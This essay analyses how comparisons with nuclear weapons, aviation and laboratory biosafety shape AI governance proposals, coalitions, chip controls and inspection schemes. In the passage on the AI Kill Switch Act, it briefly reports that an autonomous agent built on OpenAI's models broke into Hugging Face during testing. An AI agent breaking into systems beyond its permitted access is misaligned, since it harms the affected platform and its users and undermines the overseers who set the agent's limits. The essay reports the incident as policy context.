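# Nuclear, aviation and biosecurity analogies in AI safety governance, and how they join or divide coalitions

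## How an analogy enters a policy dispute and could join or split a coalition

Politicians, companies and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons, aircraft or dangerous organisms in a laboratory when they debate how to govern it. Each comparison is a historical analogy, a claim that a present problem resembles a past one closely enough for the past to guide what to do. The past technology or event is called the source case. Nuclear weapons suggest treaties, inspectors and an arms race. Aircraft suggest a regulator that approves designs and investigates crashes, and laboratory biology suggests containment and the fear of an escape. People who reason from different source cases may want different rules, or the same rule for different reasons. It is harder to establish whether the comparisons themselves move anyone to support or oppose a rule, because the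 people who use them usually also have a stake in the outcome.

### The measures and the parties

The disputes are over shared safety measures, meaning rules or commitments intended to bind several developers or states. Testing before release is the mildest, and in the United States it is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The order expressly does not create a compulsory licence, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make such reviews compulsory through their American AI Security Act.

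Some proposals go further and would let the government block a model. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed keeping advanced systems off the market until their developers complied with a federal testing programme (FedScoop, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, has circulated its own draft bill (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

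Limits on chips restrict the supply of computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to write such limits into the annual defence bill, including a proposal to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. International inspection remains a proposal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) traces one version to 2023, when OpenAI head Sam Altman and his co-authors suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The most drastic measure is a pause or a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence, and the group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Irreplaceable's campaign borrows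 from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable models. Their chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relies on internal and external auditors. Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters (its weights), so anyone can copy and run it, and the developers cannot recall it after release. Chipmakers, Nvidia above all, stand to lose sales from export limits. Governments write the rules and also compete with one another. Safety campaigners range from groups that want compulsory audits to groups that want AI work to stop.

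A coalition here means actors who back or oppose the same measure together, whether or not for the same reasons. Many coalitions in AI policy can be explained without a historical comparison. In June 2026, two House members proposed barring states from regulating the development of models. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported that a trade body for large technology firms praised the draft and the consumer group Public Citizen attacked it. Firms prefer one set of rules to fifty, and consumer groups doubted that Congress would replace the state laws with anything.

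### What an analogy does in the mind and in government

A metaphor implies a comparison between two unlike things. An analogy also claims that the likeness explains or predicts something. A frame, which is broader than both, is a way of describing a problem that specifies its cause, the party responsible and the fitting remedy. Frames often come from analogies, but they don't have to. For example, Senator Blumenthal's complaint that companies rushed unsafe products to market contains a culprit and a remedy without mentioning any earlier technology.

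The psychologist Dedre Gentner worked out how people get from a comparison to a conclusion. In the account that Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed, people think of a domain as a set of objects, with attributes of single objects and relations between objects. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute and REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation. To draw an analogy, a person pairs each object *b* in the familiar domain with an object *t* in the new one, and then follows three rules:

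- Discard attributes. From A(*b*₁) nothing follows about *t*₁.
- Try to keep relations. R(*b*₁, *b*₂) suggests R(*t*₁, *t*₂).
- Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, above all a system held together by a higher-order relation such as CAUSE, which links other relations. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets. Hearers apply the difference in mass to the atom but not the difference in heat, because mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain one another, and heat plays no part in those relations.

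The same procedure yields a familiar argument about chips. Bomb-makers need fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Because it is scarce, governments that control it can limit who builds a bomb. The analogy pairs fissile material with advanced chips and the bomb with a frontier model, which suggests that governments can limit who builds such models by controlling chips. Hatz finds this reasoning in several proposals, including one called "Chips for Peace". The fact that chips are not radioactive doesn't count against the analogy, because radioactivity is an attribute, but a broken relation would be a serious objection. For example, every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a developer needs a very large stock of chips to train a model and far fewer to run a copy of it. Gentner's rules predict which inference people will draw, but not whether it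 is true.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) took the subject into government. Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and to send ground troops to the South, and he identified six diagnostic tasks for which decision-makers used analogies. The Korean War, which in his view influenced them most, served for all six:

- defining the situation (a communist North was attacking its southern neighbour)
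- assessing the stakes (aggression left alone would lead to a larger war)
- finding a remedy (American troops)
- predicting its chance of success (intervention had saved South Korea)
- judging whether it was right (the South was the victim of an attack)
- warning of its dangers (China had entered the Korean War and might enter this one).

The last task matters most for Khong's case. A general wish to resist communism would have been consistent with several military options, including much heavier bombing. The memory of China's intervention helps explain why President Johnson's advisers settled on gradual escalation. On this view, an analogy can determine which option an actor chooses when their interests leave several open. It can also mislead. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that the kind of reasoning Khong described has the same structure and weaknesses whether someone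 is planning a date or an invasion.

The broadest survey for AI is *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI. Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors and analogies affect how a new technology is developed and governed. First, they affect which inventions attract engineers and money. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels", for example, helped keep engineers interested through an industry downturn. Second, they affect which academic fields study the consequences. Third, they help set the regulatory agenda. Maas places their effect on coalitions at this stage, because groups can campaign together more easily when they accept the same term. Fourth, they make policymakers more likely to notice some remedies and overlook others. If AI is a "product", for example, product safety law looks sufficient, although it may miss dangers that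 arise while a model is still in development. Fifth, legislators and courts use analogies to extend existing law to new cases. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, while their opponents have compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements.

Maas then collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by what they describe:

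- what AI is, for example a brain, a black box or an alien
- how it works, for example as an evolutionary process or a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them
- how people relate to it, for example as a tool, an animal or a legal person
- how people use it, for example as a weapon, an adviser or a new electricity
- what side effects it has, for example as a pollutant or a cause of global catastrophe.

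Nuclear weapons appear in the group on use as the model of a "critical strategic asset", an entry that draws attention to races between states and to proliferation. Aircraft and pathogens have no entry of their own, and the closest entry to the aviation comparison is AI as a product. A policymaker who hears only the nuclear, aviation and biology comparisons is therefore choosing from a small part of the list, and all three concern technologies that states already control closely.

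### Three accounts of the link with coalitions

Khong's work supports the view that an analogy shapes what actors want. On this view, a legislator with no settled opinion on AI hears it compared to the atomic bomb, concludes that the danger is its spread, and begins to favour export limits. Colleagues who heard it compared to aircraft favour an approval process. Coalitions then form around these comparisons, and a new comparison can break them up. This account is most plausible when actors are new to a subject, as most legislators were to frontier AI until recently, and when no single remedy clearly serves their interests.

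The causation could just as easily run the other way, with actors choosing analogies that suit what they already want. The copyright suits are a clear example, since it is implausible that the collage metaphor persuaded the plaintiffs to sue. Maas gives another example, in which social media platforms resisted the label "media company" because it would have brought heavier legal duties. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) applies to AI the sociological idea of a "framing contest", in which actors promote frames that suit them and attack the legitimacy of rival frames and the people who use them, for instance by dwelling on extreme cases. If the choice of analogy only follows interest, a coalition would look the same without the nuclear analogy, though an actor's choice of analogy would still help observers tell where that actor stands.

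An analogy can also matter without changing anyone's mind. If it is loose enough, actors with different aims can sign the same text. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties accept a rule but leave the reasons for it open. Maas's example is the phrase "ethical AI", which is broad enough for many groups to support. "AI is like nuclear weapons" is similarly broad. Hatz notes that it has inspired calls for a national crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and for an inspectorate like the IAEA. The campaigners for a freeze appeal to the same history. Someone who wants to win a race and someone who wants to stop it can agree that AI is as serious as the bomb, even if they agree on nothing else.

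The political scientist Maarten Hajer based a theory of politics on agreements of this sort, using the British dispute over acid rain as his case. In 1993 he defined a discourse coalition as a set of story lines, the actors who voice them and the practices that conform to them (reproduced in Powerbase's *Discourse coalition*). A story line is a short account of a problem that people can repeat without mastering the science behind it, and each member of the coalition can interpret it slightly differently. Members need not meet or share values.

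Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalitions, which he first described in 1988, are tighter. Their members coordinate their actions and share core beliefs about how serious a problem is, what causes it and what kind of remedy is proper. These coalitions typically last a decade or more. A change of vocabulary should not split them, and an analogy should not join people whose core beliefs conflict. However, *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, an overview of the theory, acknowledges that it is unclear whether shared core beliefs are indispensable to forming a coalition. *Policy making and collective action* criticized the framework for not dealing carefully with collective action, the problem of getting people who agree to take on the burdens of acting together.

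Harriet Bulkeley compared the two ideas using a real dispute in *Discourse Coalitions and the Australian Climate Change Policy Network*. She found Hajer's approach useful for explaining how coalitions formed, interacted and learned, but not sufficient to explain policy outcomes. It seems sensible to expect the same for AI, where a shared story line may bring people together while votes, money and the timing of accidents decide the resulting policy.

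### One power, three source cases

The differences between the analogies become concrete when someone drafts a law. For example, four American proposals include some form of government power to stop the release of a model, but they distribute that power differently. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the threshold for the oldest of the four.

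| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers the power | Which systems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Planned deployment; the system waits until its developer shows compliance | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | FedScoop; Biometric Update |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Homeland Security Department, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | An incident outside structured testing | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue the year before | Broadband Breakfast |
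| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | National Security Agency (NSA) reviews, under Commerce Department rules | Planned release or a substantial modification; 30 days, with a possible 30 more | "Covered foundation models" | MeriTalk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Frontier models | Reuters |

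Someone who reasons from nuclear weapons sees a capability that must not spread, and so aims for non-proliferation. They would give control to a security agency, which can handle secrets, or eventually to an international body. Controls would apply once someone had the capability, or a certain quantity of a scarce input to it, even if no harm had occurred. Those who already hold the capability tend to be exempt, as the treaty on non-proliferation exempted the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Security agencies and established developers on good terms with them gain from this arrangement. Newcomers lose, chipmakers lose foreign customers, and open-weight developers lose most, since on this view publishing weights is proliferation by definition. The NSA review fits this pattern, as does the programme at the Energy Department, which also looks after the American nuclear arsenal.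 The arrangement causes resentment among those left outside. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

In the aviation analogy, AI is a useful machine that must be safe enough for the public, and a civilian regulator staffed by engineers holds the power. Certification (official approval of a design before use) requires the developer to prove its case first, and after approval a serious accident can ground the whole type. Test flights are exempt from the full requirements, and by extension so are models that stay inside the laboratory. Large firms that can afford the paperwork gain, along with independent auditors and cautious customers. Small firms lose unless the law makes allowance for size, as the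 FRONTIER Act, another House bill, does. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Open-weight developers lose here too, but for a different reason. An aircraft with a new wing needs a new approval, and a published model may have thousands of modified versions with no single firm answerable for them. Over time the regulator may also come to depend on the knowledge of the firms it oversees and protect them from rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture.

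A biosafety officer would object that release is the wrong moment to intervene, because the dangerous work has already been done. In laboratory biology, the institution's own safety committee, the research funder and the public health authorities share the power to intervene. Oversight depends on the kind of organism and experiment, graded by biosafety level (a scale of containment rules that grow stricter with the danger). Low-risk work is exempt, but testing is covered because it may itself be dangerous. Developers with secure facilities and large safety staffs would do best under this scheme, although even they would have to accept a halt to internal work, which an aviation-style regulator might leave alone. Researchers who want to publish would lose. Open-weight developers would lose again, because released weights would be treated like an organism that copies itself and can't be recalled.

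The difference between an aviation rule and a laboratory rule has already come up with the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast observed that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Read strictly, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. A drafter thinking about laboratory escapes would probably have started with incidents that begin during testing.

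These comparisons divide the parties along different lines. All three leave open-weight developers worse off, so a coalition for restricting published weights could include people who reason from any of them. Chipmakers have reason to resist the nuclear comparison, because it is the only one in which controls on inputs are central. Frontier developers have reason to prefer aviation to biology. Security officials and consumer advocates could both endorse a statement that the government may stop a dangerous model, but then disagree about whether the NSA or a civilian agency should have that power.

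Anthropic's draft fits none of the three source cases well. It would have a judge act on proof of imminent harm, which is closer to an ordinary court injunction than to an inspectorate, a certificate or a containment rule. One possible explanation is Anthropic's own interests. In June 2026 American export controls halted access to two of its models for more than two weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and the draft would bar officials from suspending a model except through the court procedure. A firm with that experience has an obvious reason to want the power to be narrow and held by a judge. But Anthropic says the draft puts into law a framework it had already published, so the episode may have had little influence on the draft.

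### What would count as evidence

If an analogy shapes what actors want, some actors should change position after they encounter it, while their interests stay the same. Both conditions are hard to satisfy. Lawmakers heard warnings about AI for years, and the Kill Switch Act came within two days of a disclosed breach. When an accident and an analogy circulate in the same week, either could explain a change of position. The most useful cases would be actors who changed position in a quiet period, or who told colleagues in private that the analogy had changed their view. People have less reason to perform in private records, which is why Khong relied on them.

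Another test is to find actors with similar interests who use different analogies and take opposing positions. Two frontier developers of similar size, both selling access to closed models, have similar reasons to welcome or resist a licence. If one compares AI to aircraft and supports the licence while the other speaks of an arms race and opposes it, their interests alone don't explain the split well. The test's weakness is that companies that look similar from outside may differ in their government contracts, their dependence on foreign sales or how far ahead they believe they are.

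Adopted texts can also carry features of a source case. A feature that the rule's purpose does not require, such as an odd exemption or a voting rule copied from a treaty, would be strong evidence of borrowing. Inspection is weak evidence, because any sensible law on dangerous technology will include some form of it. Drafters evidently borrow from recent AI law too, so a bill's resemblance to aviation or arms control may have come through earlier AI rules. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act matches the period in Trump's executive order of the same year, and The News International noted that the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft resembles a clause in California's SB 53.

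If the loose-analogy account is right instead, support should be widest while a proposal is vague and shrink as clauses on authority, triggers and exemptions are added. Coalition members should also give incompatible reasons for the same vote. Researchers can look for these patterns through process tracing, which means following one case in sequence and checking at each step what every rival explanation predicts. A single case rarely shows which explanation is right, since an actor may have chosen an analogy because it served their interests and later come to believe it.

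### The objection to arguing by analogy

Many people who work on AI would prefer to drop the comparisons because listeners mistake an analogy for an argument. A comparison with the bomb can show that a technology might threaten everyone, but not that AI does, and speakers treat the first claim as proof of the second. They also choose their comparisons selectively. An opponent of regulation can just as easily cite electricity, which is also in Maas's collection, and reach the opposite conclusion. Maas adds that a prominent analogy keeps people from noticing others, may leave out a key trait of the technology or invent one, and makes it harder to understand the technology on its own terms. In law, courts and agencies can go on applying a comparison after its defects have become plain.

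The nuclear comparison has obvious defects of this kind. Hatz lists the usual ones: AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology; AI systems are digital and hard to detect; private actors play a large part in developing them; experts disagree about the risks; and the pace and direction of development are uncertain. After reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, she argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close likeness. It gives researchers concepts for describing strategic situations, including how they differ, and provides cautionary examples of failed policies. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, because governments once discussed equally ambitious ones.

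That reply has a weak point. Hatz selected works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so her sample probably leaves out authors who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. She also counts it as a benefit when a study concludes that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is reasonable as a defence of scholarship, but it makes the usefulness of the comparison very hard to disprove. Legislators at hearings also usually hear the comparison without the list of differences.

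The better defence is that an analogy can produce a hypothesis which other evidence then confirms or refutes. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other, with features of patent races to build a formal model of competition in AI. In the model, investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result depends on the model's assumptions, so readers can examine it without accepting that AI resembles a bomb. The inference about chips can be examined in the same way. Controls on chips will limit who trains frontier models if advanced chips stay scarce, inspectors can find them and finished weights do not leak, and researchers can investigate each of these conditions.

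## Nuclear history: what comparisons with arms control show

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of different parts of nuclear history. Some have the Manhattan Project in mind and want their country to build the most powerful systems first. Others recall the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other, and expect rival AI powers to deter one another similarly. Still others think of treaties and inspectors. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes experts and officials drawing on all of this history when they discuss superintelligence. The treaty comparison directly supports shared safety measures, while the Manhattan Project comparison usually discourages them.

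### Race, deterrence and control

The race argument is that a decisive technology will let its first owner dictate terms, that a rival is already pursuing it, and that the government must therefore get there first. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. A government that took this advice would have to find money, electricity and chips, keep the work secret, and deny rivals the same resources. Firms would probably gain contracts and quicker permits, and accept security clearances and some state direction in return. Nobody would ask rival states to do anything, since the purpose is to get the technology before they do.

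In the original atomic race, the United States had a weak competitor. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German project was far from producing one, but the Manhattan Project continued.

People who describe AI development as a race don't necessarily support racing. The historian Niall Ferguson considers the contest between the United States and China the most dangerous arms race in history, and warns that its dangers will not go away on their own. The scholars whose work Hatz reviewed tend to reserve the term "arms race" for military applications of AI, because AI as a whole has uses across the economy.

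The superpowers deterred each other from attacking by keeping enough nuclear weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker in retaliation. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted this idea in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). As Hatz describes it, rivals that can attack each other's critical AI infrastructure might not dare to seek dominance alone through superintelligence. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States would have to make clear that it will retaliate against any destabilising AI project, expand its capacity for cyberattack and watch rival programmes more closely. Developers would have to accept that their data centres are targets.

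MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. During the Cold War, states threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are closer precedents. But unlike China or the United States, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Iraq continued its work in secret after the strike. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it. MAIM also requires each side to recognize when a rival's project is becoming dangerous, which is much harder than detecting a missile launch. Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, use deterrence for nearly the opposite purpose. They suggest that states could threaten retaliation for attacks on AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers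 can coexist.

The strongest form of control is international ownership, in which states hand the dangerous work to a common body. A treaty can instead limit who may hold a capability, with inspectors checking compliance. Several AI proposals follow these models. "Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe, combines domestic regulation of frontier AI, broad sharing of its benefits and joint restrictions on supplies to states that don't join. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed letting only states with adequate domestic regulation own powerful chips, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian summary of a critical essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Under any of these schemes, states would give up some sovereignty, and firms would have to report their chips and admit inspectors. Under international ownership, firms would also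 lose their most advanced work.

The three arguments can support the same measure. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine deterrence with American competitiveness and with limits on the spread of chips, which TIME says the country should treat "more like uranium". Someone who wants to win a race can back chip controls because they slow China down, while a supporter of international control can back them because inspectors need something to count. Their coalition would be strained if China offered to accept inspection in return for chips. The supporter of international control would want to negotiate, but a deal would remove the advantage over China that the other wanted from the controls.

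### What Hatz's review covers

Hatz searched Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. The 43 works she kept had to focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She sorted them into four problem areas:

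- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation.

Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress that the agency's model would transfer poorly to AI, while writers on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic that governments can adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Earlier studies concentrated on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to prevent a danger that did not yet exist, and recent ones look more often at the later treaties and inspectorates. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing faster than researchers can settle on the right precedent.

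Her argument that the comparison is useful even without close similarity is easiest to judge case by case. The review does not test whether any of the lessons is correct, and it could hardly do so, since, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the invention of nuclear weapons is a single case. The accounts of individual studies below follow Hatz's summaries, with general history added for context.

### International control, 1944 to 1951

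Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials and scientists wrote for the State Department, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The group believed that inspectors alone could not police rival national programmes. Under its plan, nobody but the authority could lawfully run such a plant, so any plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

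Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons before controls. In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had effectively failed, since the Security Council could not act against a Soviet veto.

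Boudreaux and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union feared lasting American dominance. The order of the steps supports this, because the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to the authority while the Americans were still armed. Zaidi and Dafoe give a wider set of causes, including growing Cold War hostility, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Stalin may also have simply wanted a bomb and found no terms acceptable, since he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

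The episode fits the previous section's account of loose agreements fairly well. In January 1946 the General Assembly voted unanimously to set up the commission and to seek the elimination of atomic weapons. The coalition was widest while "control" could mean either disarming the Americans or inspecting the Soviets, and it broke up within a year, once Baruch and his Soviet counterpart specified who would act first. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about the original idea and have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal model for emerging technologies. They admit that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and that it has no modern precedent.

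### Why the non-proliferation treaty succeeded

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the weapons from spreading further. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, so their coalition did not depend on trust or shared values.

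States without nuclear weapons had different reasons to join. They promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection by the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. In exchange they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the armed states would negotiate towards disarmament. Some also preferred that their neighbours stay unarmed. India refused to sign because the treaty let only some states keep the bomb, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. China and France, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, joined only in 1992.

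The treaty's contribution to later restraint is disputed. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. The *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, attributes much of the restraint to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes under American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil turned to regional cooperation after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid was ending. States that were determined to build a bomb and could withstand pressure, such as North Korea, eventually built one.

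This is a good argument against treating the treaty as self-enforcing, but it doesn't show that the treaty was useless. A state that gave up the bomb to save money still had to convince its neighbours, and inspection gave it a way to do so. For AI, the essay's examples suggest that a control coalition would need an inspectorate and also members willing to offer guarantees and apply pressure. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that such a coalition can form until the major powers share some understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

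### Secrecy and safety cooperation

Some supporters of control have tried to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. In 1939, Szilard asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, though American journals later began to hold papers back. In a 2015 study included in Hatz's review, Katja Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Voluntary secrecy is fragile because one group that refuses can undo it, and a scientist who suspects that others will publish has little reason to wait.

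Official secrecy did not hold either. Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a design closely copied from the Nagasaki bomb. He concludes that developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. Rivals would then follow so closely that little time would remain for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. American secrecy also divided allies. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, even though British scientists had worked on the bomb, and Britain then built its own.

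Jeffrey Ding studied a narrower form of cooperation, in which rivals keep their weapons but help each other avoid accidents. He compared US attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. Both sides gain from preventing accidental explosions, so the officials and engineers responsible for safety are natural supporters of sharing, while those responsible for secrets are its natural opponents. Ding found that the outcome depends on trust and on how complex the technology is. Governments can share a simple principle in a document, but sharing a complex device may require engineers from both sides to work together, which risks revealing how each side's weapons work.

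One device Ding considers is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. An AI equivalent would presumably be a control that stops unauthorised people from running a model. By Ding's reasoning, rival developers would risk little by exchanging a list of dangerous behaviours to test for, but they would hesitate to explain controls built deep into their systems. Safety cooperation of this kind does not require agreement on limiting AI, so it can begin with a much smaller coalition than a treaty needs.

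### How nuclear inspection works

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. Inspectors visit to check that the facilities match the designs and the material matches the declaration.

After that the inspectors do something close to bookkeeping, known as material accountancy. Each facility keeps records for a defined area, and at intervals the operator measures what is there. The difference between the expected and the measured amounts is the "material unaccounted for":

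MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant begins with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should hold 105 kg. A measurement of 104.6 kg leaves 0.4 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors must decide whether that is theft or measurement error, and they need a standard for how large a loss matters. The IAEA's standard is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture.

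Accountancy works best in small or simple facilities. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits.

These safeguards apply to declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it report on more of their supply chain, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and admit inspectors to more places, often with a day's notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear material. If the agency finds that a state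 has broken its obligations, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot force states to comply, and critics of a similar agency for AI often mention the IAEA's past difficulties with enforcement.

### Applying the steps to chips and model weights

| Step | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an inventory | Owners can list chips by serial number, and inspectors can compare the lists with makers' sales records | A developer can list its models, but inspectors can't establish that the list of copies is complete |
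| Balance the books | Chips are whole items, so a count has almost no measurement error and a missing chip shows up as a shortfall | Copying takes nothing away from the original, so the books still balance after a theft |
| Set a significant quantity | The number depends on the speed of the chips, the length of training and the efficiency of the method | One complete copy is enough |
| Seal and watch | Seals and cameras can show that chips stayed in place, but not what they computed | Inspectors would have to watch every machine and network connection with access to the file |
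| Search for undeclared sites | Chips leave no radioactive traces, though purchases, electricity use and cooling offer clues | A copy fits on ordinary storage devices and needs no special building |

A threshold number of chips would be much less stable than the threshold of 8 kg for plutonium. Suppose a treaty restricted training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and does useful work at 40 per cent of that rate, completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A developer would therefore need around 32,000 chips to reach the treaty limit in 90 days, or about 8,000 if it trained for a year. A method that needed half the computation to produce an equally capable model would halve both numbers. An inspectorate would have to keep revising the chip threshold, and each revision would renew the dispute over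 which developers it covers.

Accountancy depends on nuclear material being in only one place at a time. This is also true of chips, but weights can be copied, and better measurement would not solve that problem. The closest nuclear parallel to stolen weights is a stolen bomb design. Libya obtained one from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it didn't have enough fissile material to build a bomb. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues note that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium. They still favour governing computing power, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms offer no similar means of control.

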